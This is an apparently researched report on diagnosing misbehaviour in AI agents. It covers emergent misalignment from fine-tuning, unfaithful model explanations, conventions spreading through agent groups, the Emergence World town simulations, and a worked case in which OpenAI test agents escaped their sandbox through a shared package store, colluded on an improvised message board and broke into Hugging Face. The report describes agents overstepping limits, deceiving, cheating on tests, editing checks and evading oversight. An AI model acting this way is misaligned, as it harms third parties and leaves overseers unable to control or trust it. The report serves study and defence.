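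Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping training early, but the right moment is hard to know in advance. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another, so a developer who relied on the first run would have stopped the second too late. The effect is also less common than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models showed it with both seeds. They note that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

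Checkpoints date a change without explaining it. For that, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme or style. Their method had four steps:

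1. Run the original and the retrained model on the same 44 prompts, and measure how much the average activity of each feature changed.
2. Select the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that increased most.
3. Artificially strengthen each one in the original model to see whether it causes misbehaviour, and weaken it in the retrained model to see whether the misbehaviour stops.
4. Look at the texts that activate the most influential features in order to work out what they represent.

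The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models. This third step is necessary because a feature can change during training without affecting the behaviour.

The toxic persona feature also gave early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. Misbehaviour became measurable when between 25% and 75% of the data was bad, depending on the subject. But the OpenAI researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for, could produce it easily, and had retrained the model only briefly. To partly test a search without knowledge of the behaviour, they ranked features by their activity on the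 training data alone. The toxic persona and three related features were still among the top 100, although somebody would have had to recognise their importance.

Giordani offers a rival account of the mechanism, arguing that training on insecure code wears away a model's earlier alignment and lets older behaviour return. In his experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder, the retrained model and the model from before alignment gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer that the aligned version suppressed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more, which fits this account. However, Wang and colleagues saw about as much misbehaviour after retraining a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training as after retraining one that had. Losing that training therefore can't be the whole explanation, though both processes may contribute. The dispute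 does not affect the findings about which datasets produce the behaviour.

The remaining task is to trace a feature back to particular texts. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3, strengthening one of these features produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. They then searched a million web documents and found that many of those that activated the features most were about villains, domination or harm.

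Training on these documents did not reliably produce the trait. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. Vetter and colleagues also had a language model write questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised Gemma 3's rate of misaligned answers to 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherence. Questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0%. Both the subject and the form of the data therefore seem to matter, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of the machine-written style.

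Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational. A document that activates a feature did not necessarily help to create it, and they had to use a public collection of web pages because the models' developers have not published the training data. A direct test would be to train a model from scratch without the suspected documents, but they could not afford to do this.

### What operators can conclude without that access

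Most operators can't inspect a model's features or checkpoints, but the experiments on educational code didn't require this. Dubiński and colleagues used OpenAI's service for training customised models, which is open to paying customers.

| Access | Useful comparison | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and harness | Replays with conditions varied jointly | Which conditions under the operator's control matter |
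| Several versions of the model | The same tasks on each version | Whether the behaviour came with a new version |
| A service for further training | Copies trained with and without the suspect data, using several seeds | Which part of the operator's own data matters |
| Internal activity | Strengthening and weakening features | Which features influence the behaviour |
| The original training process | Checkpoints, or training without some of the data | When the behaviour appeared and which data contributed |

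An operator with only the first kind of access can still find a fix. In the invented replay, it would learn that removing the shared script prevents nearly all the edits, whether the underlying tendency came from web pages, human feedback or something else. The tendency could still appear elsewhere, because the model is unchanged.

Operators that train their own customised models can also change the training settings, even when they can't see intermediate checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein reduced GPT-4o's learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, to 3% of its usual value. This eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the intended task.

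If a behaviour appears with a new version that the operator did not train, the most useful step is to send the developer a small reproducible example with the rates under each condition. A report such as "The agent edits tests in 12% of runs with these two conditions and in 0.3% or less without either" gives the developer's staff conditions to test on their checkpoints, whereas a single alarming transcript would leave them to search for those conditions themselves.

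### A model's own account of its reasons

Asking a model why it did something may produce a useful answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe the process that produced the action. Turpin, Michael and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

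A chain of thought written before an action is usually better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, because it existed when the model chose the action and may have influenced the choice. A later explanation often relies on a transcript that anyone could read. To check how much the explanation adds, an operator can show the model a transcript containing an action it never took and ask for the reason. If the model explains the invented action just as confidently, its explanation of the real one is weak evidence.

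A model's claim that it misunderstood the task is weak evidence of confusion, because a model trying to hide something might say the same. A more specific claim is more useful because people can test it. If the agent's reasoning mentions a script in shared storage, the operator can delete the script and run the replay again.

Explanations are also more convincing when they agree with another kind of evidence. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models rewarded for bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought. The phrase alone could have been a figure of speech, but it agreed with the separate finding that persona features controlled similar misbehaviour in GPT-4o.

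*Model Incrimination* gives investigators six practice environments, each involving concerning behaviour by a model, and a protocol that begins with generating hypotheses about the cause. A model's account of its reasons is a good source of hypotheses and can include some the investigators would not have thought of, such as Gemini's idea that the shutdown notice was the real puzzle.

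## Behaviour that arises among many agents

An agent's behaviour in a group depends partly on the other agents, so an operator who tests it alone leaves out some of the conditions that shape its behaviour. Xing and Lin (2025) point out in *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, that a group can produce unintended results even when each agent behaves as intended. The clearest demonstration comes from a simple game in which researchers controlled everything the agents read, unlike on Moltbook.

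### A preference that only the group had

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment in which groups of 24 agents played the naming game. Software picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions, and its instructions didn't mention a group. All the agents in a group ran on the same model.

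The groups had ten letters to choose from and settled on a single one, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. The experiment rewarded agreement within pairs, but not across the whole group.

Ashery and colleagues then offered the agents just two letters, Q and M. They compared the choices of single agents with no history to the letter that whole groups settled on.

| Model | Single agents that chose M first | Groups that settled on M |
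|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the single-agent figures differs significantly from 50%. But if the groups had no preference either, all 40 would settle on the same letter only about once in 550 billion experiments. The evidence for Claude is much weaker, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, 24 of 40 settled on F, which could easily be chance. The collective bias is very strong for some models and letters and unproven for others.

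In Llama 3.1, the bias came from how agents reacted to failure. After a match, an agent almost always repeated its choice, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. Agents did this nearly equally for the letters M and Q until they had failed twice in a row. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, 56% of choices were M. Agents then met partners who chose M more often, so choosing M succeeded more often and the preference grew.

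These percentages came from single agents that researchers had given particular histories, so testing agents singly could have exposed the asymmetry, but only if the tester knew which histories to try. With two letters and five remembered interactions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full histories. With ten letters there are 100⁵, or 10 billion. How often each history occurs also depends on the group, so it is much easier to run the group than to choose histories for single agents.

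### How few agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also measured how firmly groups held to a convention. They started each group in full agreement on one letter and then introduced committed agents, which always chose the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the group.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
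| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any pressure to do so. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%, which would have been a poor prediction for most of these groups. The Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory and completed only three runs per condition, so their row is not directly comparable with the others.

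All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and the agents chose between meaningless letters, so the exact thresholds are unlikely to carry over to an agent that repairs code. But a single committed agent could convert a group of 48, so an operator cannot count on the rest of a group to outvote one misconfigured agent.

### Testing for information that no member has

In the naming game, researchers could see the group's preference by counting outcomes. Coordination can be harder to see when agents contribute different things to one result. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for it using information theory, which measures in bits how much one quantity helps to predict another.

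Suppose two agents each pick heads or tails at random, and whether their picks match in this round determines whether they match in the next. One agent's pick alone doesn't help predict whether they will match in the next round, but both picks together are enough to predict it. Information theorists call this synergy. If the agents always made the same pick, and that pick determined the next result, either agent's pick would be enough to predict it, which is called redundancy.

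One of Riedl's tests gives a group the following score:

score = information that the group's current result gives about its next result − the sum of the information that each agent's current choice gives about that next result

In the example of synergy, the group's result gives one bit and each agent's choice gives none, so the score is 1. In the example of redundancy, the group's result and the two agents' choices each give one bit, so the score is −1. A positive score is a sign of synergy, but a negative one doesn't rule it out, because redundancy can hide it, so Riedl also tests pairs and trios of agents.

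The main experiments used groups of ten agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the proposals had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not see one another's proposals and did not know the size of the group. If they all adjusted in the same way, the total kept swinging past the target, so they needed to respond differently from one another.

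Small samples tend to inflate information scores, so Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle breaks the link between each agent and its own guesses. Another shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another, which keeps each agent's own pattern but removes its alignment with the others. If the real score is no higher than the shuffled ones, there is no good evidence of coordination.

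Riedl found signs of synergy in groups with plain instructions, but little alignment between the agents. Giving each agent a persona, with an occupation and personality, made the agents differ in stable ways. When the instructions also told them to think about what other agents might do, their differences began to complement one another in pursuing the target. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (*p* = 0.014). The groups did better when agents were aligned on the same goal and contributed different things.

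Riedl's result shows that one extra instruction can change how a group of agents coordinates, which is a good reason to test the group again after editing a prompt. Riedl does not claim that these groups outperform a single agent.

Few operators will calculate these scores, since real agents rarely produce one number per round, but they can still use shuffling. If two agents often seem to divide a task between them, the operator can pair one agent's transcript with its partner's transcript from a different run of the same task. If the mismatched pairs divide the work just as clearly, the task or the agents' roles probably explain the division, and the agents need not have coordinated during the run.

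### Emergence World

Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, published a longer and more lifelike experiment in May 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, which ran for up to 15 days. The agents had lasting memories, more than 120 tools, and roles such as scientist or conflict mediator. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four models.

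The table's crime counts (punches, thefts and arson) come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's online account. The deceptions are those that Akkil and colleagues confirmed against the town's records, such as an agent begging for credits, the town's currency, while claiming to have none.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
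| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

The figure of 18 excludes 11 deceptions that were part of experiments the Claude agents had declared. The totals also depend on how long the agents survived. The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day. The Claude town had 0.12 confirmed deceptions per agent per day, and the Grok town had at least 0.10.

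Emergence AI drew most attention to the Claude agents in the mixed town, which it says "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" although Claude agents had committed no crimes among themselves. But the mixed town's two Claude agents committed only 3 crimes in 8,168 actions. One agent committed all three, two of which were thefts. Neither agent committed any of the town's confirmed deceptions, so by that measure Claude agents behaved better there than among themselves.

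The Grok agents changed much more. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. But in the mixed town, only one model filled each role, and the three Grok agents were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Rotating the models among the roles could separate the effect of the neighbours from that of the role.

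It would also need many more runs. Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports that the overall outcomes were similar, but it published figures from only one representative run of each. We therefore can't tell how often Claude agents committed crimes in the other mixed runs, or whether any Claude agent ever committed one in a Claude-only town.

The published crime counts vary. Akkil and colleagues give 237 crimes for the mixed town, while the company's online account gives 352, and neither explains the difference. The differences between press accounts are smaller. The headline of Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026) rounds the Grok total to 180, while Euronews (2026) gives 183. For Gemini, Euronews reports "over 680" crimes, while Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* lists 111 arsons and 507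 physical conflicts, a total of 618 before thefts are counted.

The instructions also make the violence less surprising. They told agents they could gain influence through physical interactions, including punching and intimidating others, and then added that physical violence was criminal. An agent that punched another broke a rule, but the instructions had suggested punching.

Emergence AI concludes that autonomous systems need formally verified safety controls, meaning controls with limits that engineers have mathematically proved will hold. Its experiment provides no direct evidence that such controls would have helped, because it did not compare towns with and without them. The company also sells agent systems and may benefit if customers believe that a model's own training is not enough, which is another reason to check its conclusion. It has released prompts and logs that help outsiders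 do so.

A second version, released in September 2026, ran for 16 days and added shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports seven worlds, while *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports eight simulations. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

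The agents' language also changed. According to the Bulgarian news article *Нова притеснителна симулация*, agents running on GPT-5.5 shortened their messages and dropped grammar, while those running on Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and full of jargon. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, said there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. The change in style doesn't establish that motive, because agents can also pick up habits by copying one another. Someone could test Nitta's explanation by running several towns where agents are told that people will read their messages and several where they aren't.

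### Finding the agent and the step at fault

When a group of agents fails at a task, the operator will want to know which agent went wrong and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of how well software can answer this, using failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each failure is labelled with the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred. The paper also reports trials of three automated methods for recovering these labels from the logs.

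The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the best result for identifying the right step was only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not make the methods reliable enough for practical use.

Those models are now old, so newer ones may do better. An operator can test them on past failures whose causes are already known. If a model identifies the right step only one time in seven, it is best to treat its answer as one possible cause among several and to test each by replay.

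A single decisive step may not always exist. One natural definition is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This works well if an agent makes one serious mistake and everything else follows from it, but it has trouble with other cases:

- **Several corrections would each have been enough.** A planning agent forgets a deadline, and a checking agent approves the plan. The definition picks out the planner because it acted first, although improving the checker might prevent more failures.
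- **No single correction would have been enough.** Two agents use the wrong exchange rate in different halves of a report. Correcting either half still leaves the report wrong.
- **A correction only improves the odds.** If correcting a step raises the success rate from 10% to 40%, whether the step is decisive depends on where somebody draws the line.
- **Nobody made a mistake.** In the naming game, each agent made sensible choices given its history, and the bias came from the accumulation of those choices.

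People who have to name one step in such cases might reasonably choose different ones, so some of the low accuracy could come from asking for a single step. The operator would learn more by replaying the run with steps corrected one at a time and in combination.

### Why ten agents are not ten observations

Behaviour can spread within a group. Deepak Akkil of Emergence AI told the magazine Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 maths problems under instructions that forbade cheating. Some agents learned to cheat, and cheating suddenly spread to others. When cheating spreads this way, the individual cases are not independent evidence of how often agents cheat.

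In the naming game, groups of 24 Claude agents settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, a result that chance could produce. Counting agents instead of groups would turn the same result into 624 of 960 agents choosing M. If those choices were independent, a split that uneven would almost never happen by chance, so the bias would wrongly look certain.

Agents in a run usually influence one another only partly. Let *m* be the number of agents in a run and ρ the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always do the same thing. For estimating an average rate, the run is worth about

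*m* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

independent agents. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or 1.8.

| Correlation between agents | One run of 10 agents | One run of 100 agents | Ten runs of 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

If the correlation between agents in the same run is 0.5, increasing the run from 10 agents to 100 adds almost no information. Spreading the 100 agents over ten runs provides nine times as much information as putting them all in one. Researchers can't estimate the correlation from a single run, because they have no other run to compare it with. The safest approach is to calculate one result for each run and treat it as one observation. Riedl does something similar by testing each group separately before combining the results.

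The rule of three must also count runs rather than agents. If 30 runs of ten agents each show no collective failure, the upper bound on the share of runs with such a failure is 10%, not 1%. Similarly, the OpenAI incident described in the next section involved hundreds of agents but counts as one incident when estimating how often such incidents happen.

### Testing a group

1. **Measure the group as well as its members.** Suppose 100 runs of ten code-repair agents contain 30 agents that edit a test. The average is 3% whether those agents are in 30 different runs or make up all ten agents in three runs. But if agents acted independently at that rate, all ten would edit tests in a given run less than once in a quadrillion. The operator should therefore record how many agents in each run show the behaviour and how quickly it spreads. Charts for agent groups can then track these figures over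 time.

2. **Run the same agents without contact.** Give them the same tasks, but remove the shared files and messages. If all ten still edit tests in some runs, something else they have in common, such as an impossible task, is enough to explain it. If the clusters disappear, the contact between them mattered.

3. **Vary the composition.** Try groups that use one model and groups that mix several, and rotate the models among the roles. It is also useful to add one, two and then five agents that always show the unwanted behaviour, in an isolated copy of the system, to find out how many it takes to convert the rest.

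4. **Repeat whole runs from a fresh start.** Clear the agents' memories and shared storage each time, or restore them to the same saved state. If one run's notes carry over into the next, the runs are not independent either. To have a 95% chance of seeing a collective failure that affects one run in ten, the operator needs 29 runs.

5. **Include some runs at full size.** Small groups are cheaper, but they can behave differently. In Riedl's preliminary experiments, each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, going from three agents to 15 cuts the odds by 63%, so a pilot with three agents would have given far too optimistic a forecast.

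## A worked case: OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to do any of this. OpenAI published its account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour the same day.

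Nearly all the agents involved in the intrusion were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all fetched software packages from the same store, which ran on a program called Artifactory. They could leave text there for other agents to read, and these notes grew into a message board.

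The first note dates from 12 May, during earlier training. On 20 July, 69 days later, OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion. By then its staff had noticed parts of the behaviour four times.

### Ten weeks of signals

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No response reported |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response reported |
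| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the store | Took the store offline, saved its contents and brought up a rebuilt version with some routes blocked |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
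| 11–13 July | Agents intruded on Hugging Face | No response reported |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the store | Began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym completely |

The agent that wrote the note of 12 May needed a protein database file that it could not reach. In its reasoning text, it suggested that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and it used the note to ask for someone to upload the file. Other agents came across such notes the next day and began writing their own. A reviewer who saw only the first note might have fixed the broken task without investigating further.

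The alert of 27 June was much more informative. Responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store both as a message board and as a route through the network. They had most of the important facts two weeks before the intrusion. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI does not say why. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped, because the existing one had already raised the alert.

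On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the agents' shared credential, blocked the routes they had used to gain administrator control, and restricted their requests to the store. This was a reasonable repair for a break-in, but the agents still had a common place to leave text. The earliest transcripts that METR examined after the restart began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By just after midnight UTC, an agent had reached an outside website. By the following evening, agents had found a new way to leave notes.

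The incident's main message board began at about 23:00 on 8 July. The first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's servers came less than 54 hours later. A daily review of the agents' activity would therefore have given two chances to catch the new board before any harm to Hugging Face, while a weekly review would probably have given none.

The intrusion seems to have raised no alarm inside OpenAI. The alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and the company describes that attack as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Without that later attack, making the connection might have taken much longer.

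### Who knew what

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found the stolen credentials and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its records, so each company had evidence that explained the other's.

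The same thing had happened inside OpenAI. The internal team knew in late May that agents were using a message board and had reached the internet. Those who responded on 27 June knew about the board and ExploitGym, and those who responded on 5 July knew that someone had taken control of the store. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance on 5 and 6 July.

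These three signals concerned the same store, so a shared list of alerts, searchable by affected system, would have shown them together. On 5 July somebody could have concluded that agents in separate runs were exchanging information, that agents had reached the internet before, and that agents had controlled the store connecting them. Together, those facts were a strong reason to keep the evaluations stopped until agents could no longer pass anything to one another, not just until the known routes to administrator control were closed.

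Three related alerts are much easier to pick out in hindsight. OpenAI's report does not give the number of other alerts its staff handled in those weeks, or the number of harmless ones that mentioned the same store. If hundreds did, a search for the store's name would have produced a long list, though the words "message board" should have narrowed it down.

A brief look at random entries in the package store could also have revealed the problem. It would have taken little effort and required neither an alert nor knowing what to look for. On 20 July OpenAI copied the contents of the part of the store that served as the main board, about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million were messages or fragments of files that agents had sent. Of the rest, METR estimates that under 5% looked like ordinary use of a package store. If so, the chance that two random entries would both look ordinary was below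 0.3%. The share of ordinary-looking entries may have been higher earlier in the month.

The agents' reasoning would also have been informative. Many wrote in their chains of thought that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few wrote concerns about whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped as a result. METR's team searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which went on to do it.

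### Impossible tasks

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The best figures are about the tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever answered correctly, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI does not give the total number of tasks discussed, but we can suppose that it was 100, because the total cancels out.

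| | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| In the evaluation | 198 | 700 |
| Discussed on the board, out of 100 | 93 | 7 |
| Chance that a task was discussed | 47% | 1% |

The ratio of the two chances is

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) = 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board. The ratio could be from about 44 to 51, because the 93% is rounded.

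The association is very strong, but it doesn't prove that impossibility caused the agents to go to the board. An agent that solves its task stops working, while one that can't may search for days. Agents with unsolved tasks therefore had more time to find the board, which may explain some of the 47-fold difference. To separate the effect of impossibility from that of running time, an investigator could run agents on solvable and impossible tasks for the same fixed time, in an isolated copy of the system.

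The tasks that were never solved also aren't necessarily the impossible ones. METR reports an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be attacked through the intended flaw, which would be about 270 to 360 of OpenAI's 898 tasks if its set is typical. But OpenAI's models had solved all but 198, so at least 70 tasks that should have been impossible had a correct answer on record. Either the estimate is too high, or some agents got the right answer by another route. If they did, the "solved" group contains some impossible tasks, and the true difference between possible and impossible tasks could be even larger than 47-fold.

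An impossible task was also not enough by itself to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents after the restart, and about 1,200 used the main board. Suppose there were 20,000 agents, the smallest number "tens of thousands" would normally mean, and the tasks were divided evenly among them. About 4,400 agents would have had an unsolved task, and at most 27% of those used the board. With 50,000 agents, the figure falls to at most 11%. Something else must have influenced which agents found the board and joined in.

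### Long runs and a shared store

One likely influence is how long the agents kept trying. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI gave them a range of reasoning limits, some far above what its customers can use. Agents with higher limits took part in the board at higher rates.

This is better evidence of a cause than the comparison of tasks, because OpenAI, not the agents, set the limits. It still doesn't show whether long reasoning makes an agent more willing to break rules or just gives it more time to come across the board. An operator deciding how long to let an agent run may not need to know which is right, since a shorter limit would reduce the risk either way. It would also reduce the number of difficult tasks the agent completes honestly.

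The shared store made the notes possible, and it made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of others. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents with the same task found one another and divided up the work. One agent close to the end of its time limit passed its notes to a newly started agent with the same task and a much longer one. The newer agent then gave out hundreds of assignments.

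Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only other agents. OpenAI had limited what each run could do, but no limit on a single run can account for this behaviour. It resembles the spread of a convention in the naming game, except that these agents had tools and much more time.

These conditions probably interacted, since an impossible task gave an agent a reason to search, a long run gave it time, and the store gave it something to find. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the conditions separately and in combination, so we can't say how much difference each one made. Removing this store might not have prevented all contact, because METR found that the agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services, although most of their messages went to the main board.

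### What the agents had learned in training

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research prototype and the other 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it. We can't conclude that the prototype was more prone to the behaviour, because neither report gives the number of agents launched with each model. If 95% of all the agents launched ran on the prototype, the two models would have been about equally prone to it.

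After the incident, OpenAI's staff searched the chains of thought from past training to see when the behaviour had started. In runs that contributed to the prototype, they found these trends:

| Behaviour | Trend as training continued |
|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | Rose |
| Probing systems outside the task | Rose |
| Unauthorised communication of any kind | Roughly constant |
| More serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data | Rose sharply |

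The last two rows show that a monitor's control chart of all unauthorised messages would have stayed level while the messages became more serious. A separate chart of the serious cases would have shown the change, but only if someone had decided beforehand what counted as serious.

Training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied the code and was rewarded for a correct answer. Reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI was using, makes rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI also says that the prototype's agents had been trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. Training during the weeks when nobody acted on the May observation may therefore have strengthened the tendencies that appeared in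 July.

OpenAI thinks the agents began improvising message boards because they generalised from legitimate training in which they used an official tool to collaborate. That is plausible, but the trends can't confirm it. A better test would be to train copies of a model with and without the tool, using several random seeds, and count the improvised messages. By the time OpenAI's staff ran the searches, they also knew what the behaviour looked like, which the company says helped them find it, so the same search would have been harder in early May.

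### The hundredfold drop

During the evaluation, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and the agents ran without the production harness and system prompt that customers get. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents working on ExploitGym compromise systems outside their task. Using the production harness and system prompt could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100.

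This suggests that the research setup was an important condition, but OpenAI gives few details about the result. One passage attributes it to ChatGPT's harness and prompt, while another attributes it to those of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI doesn't report how often the agents misbehaved in the original setup or how many runs it did. If half of them misbehaved, then by the rule of three OpenAI would need about 600 runs without misbehaviour to show that the new rate was below 0.5%. If 5% misbehaved, it would need about 6,000 to show the same proportional drop, to below 0.05%.

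The harness and the prompt also changed together, so it is unclear which one produced the improvement. Codex's system prompt encourages the model to stay within its limits and avoid harmful actions. If those instructions produced most of the improvement, other operators could easily copy them. Testing the new prompt in the old harness, and the old prompt in the new harness, would show how much each change contributed.

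Even a hundredfold drop may not be enough when many agents share a system. If the drop had applied equally to all 1,200 agents on the main board, about 12 would have remained, and it took only one to start the board. Those 12 might have been too few to keep it going, or their messages might have drawn in others. A test of agents working alone can't show which would have happened, so OpenAI would need to compare the two setups in whole groups, with some notes already in the store.

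### How METR and Redwood Research investigated

Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report.

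To study the message board, the team worked from the 1.2 million entries that began with the marker agents used for their notes. Most entries were fragments, because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After software reassembled the pieces, the team had more than 70,000 messages and files.

Getting a fair set of transcripts took longer. On the first visit OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, on the second visit the team drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the team traced only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, which meant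 the investigators had been working without most of the evidence.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 more transcripts under a simpler selection rule, which covered ExploitGym runs from the relevant week that mentioned the main board. This brought the total to about 1,300, and the team repeated the check with 100 new messages.

| Result for each message | Number |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote it | 93 |
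| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

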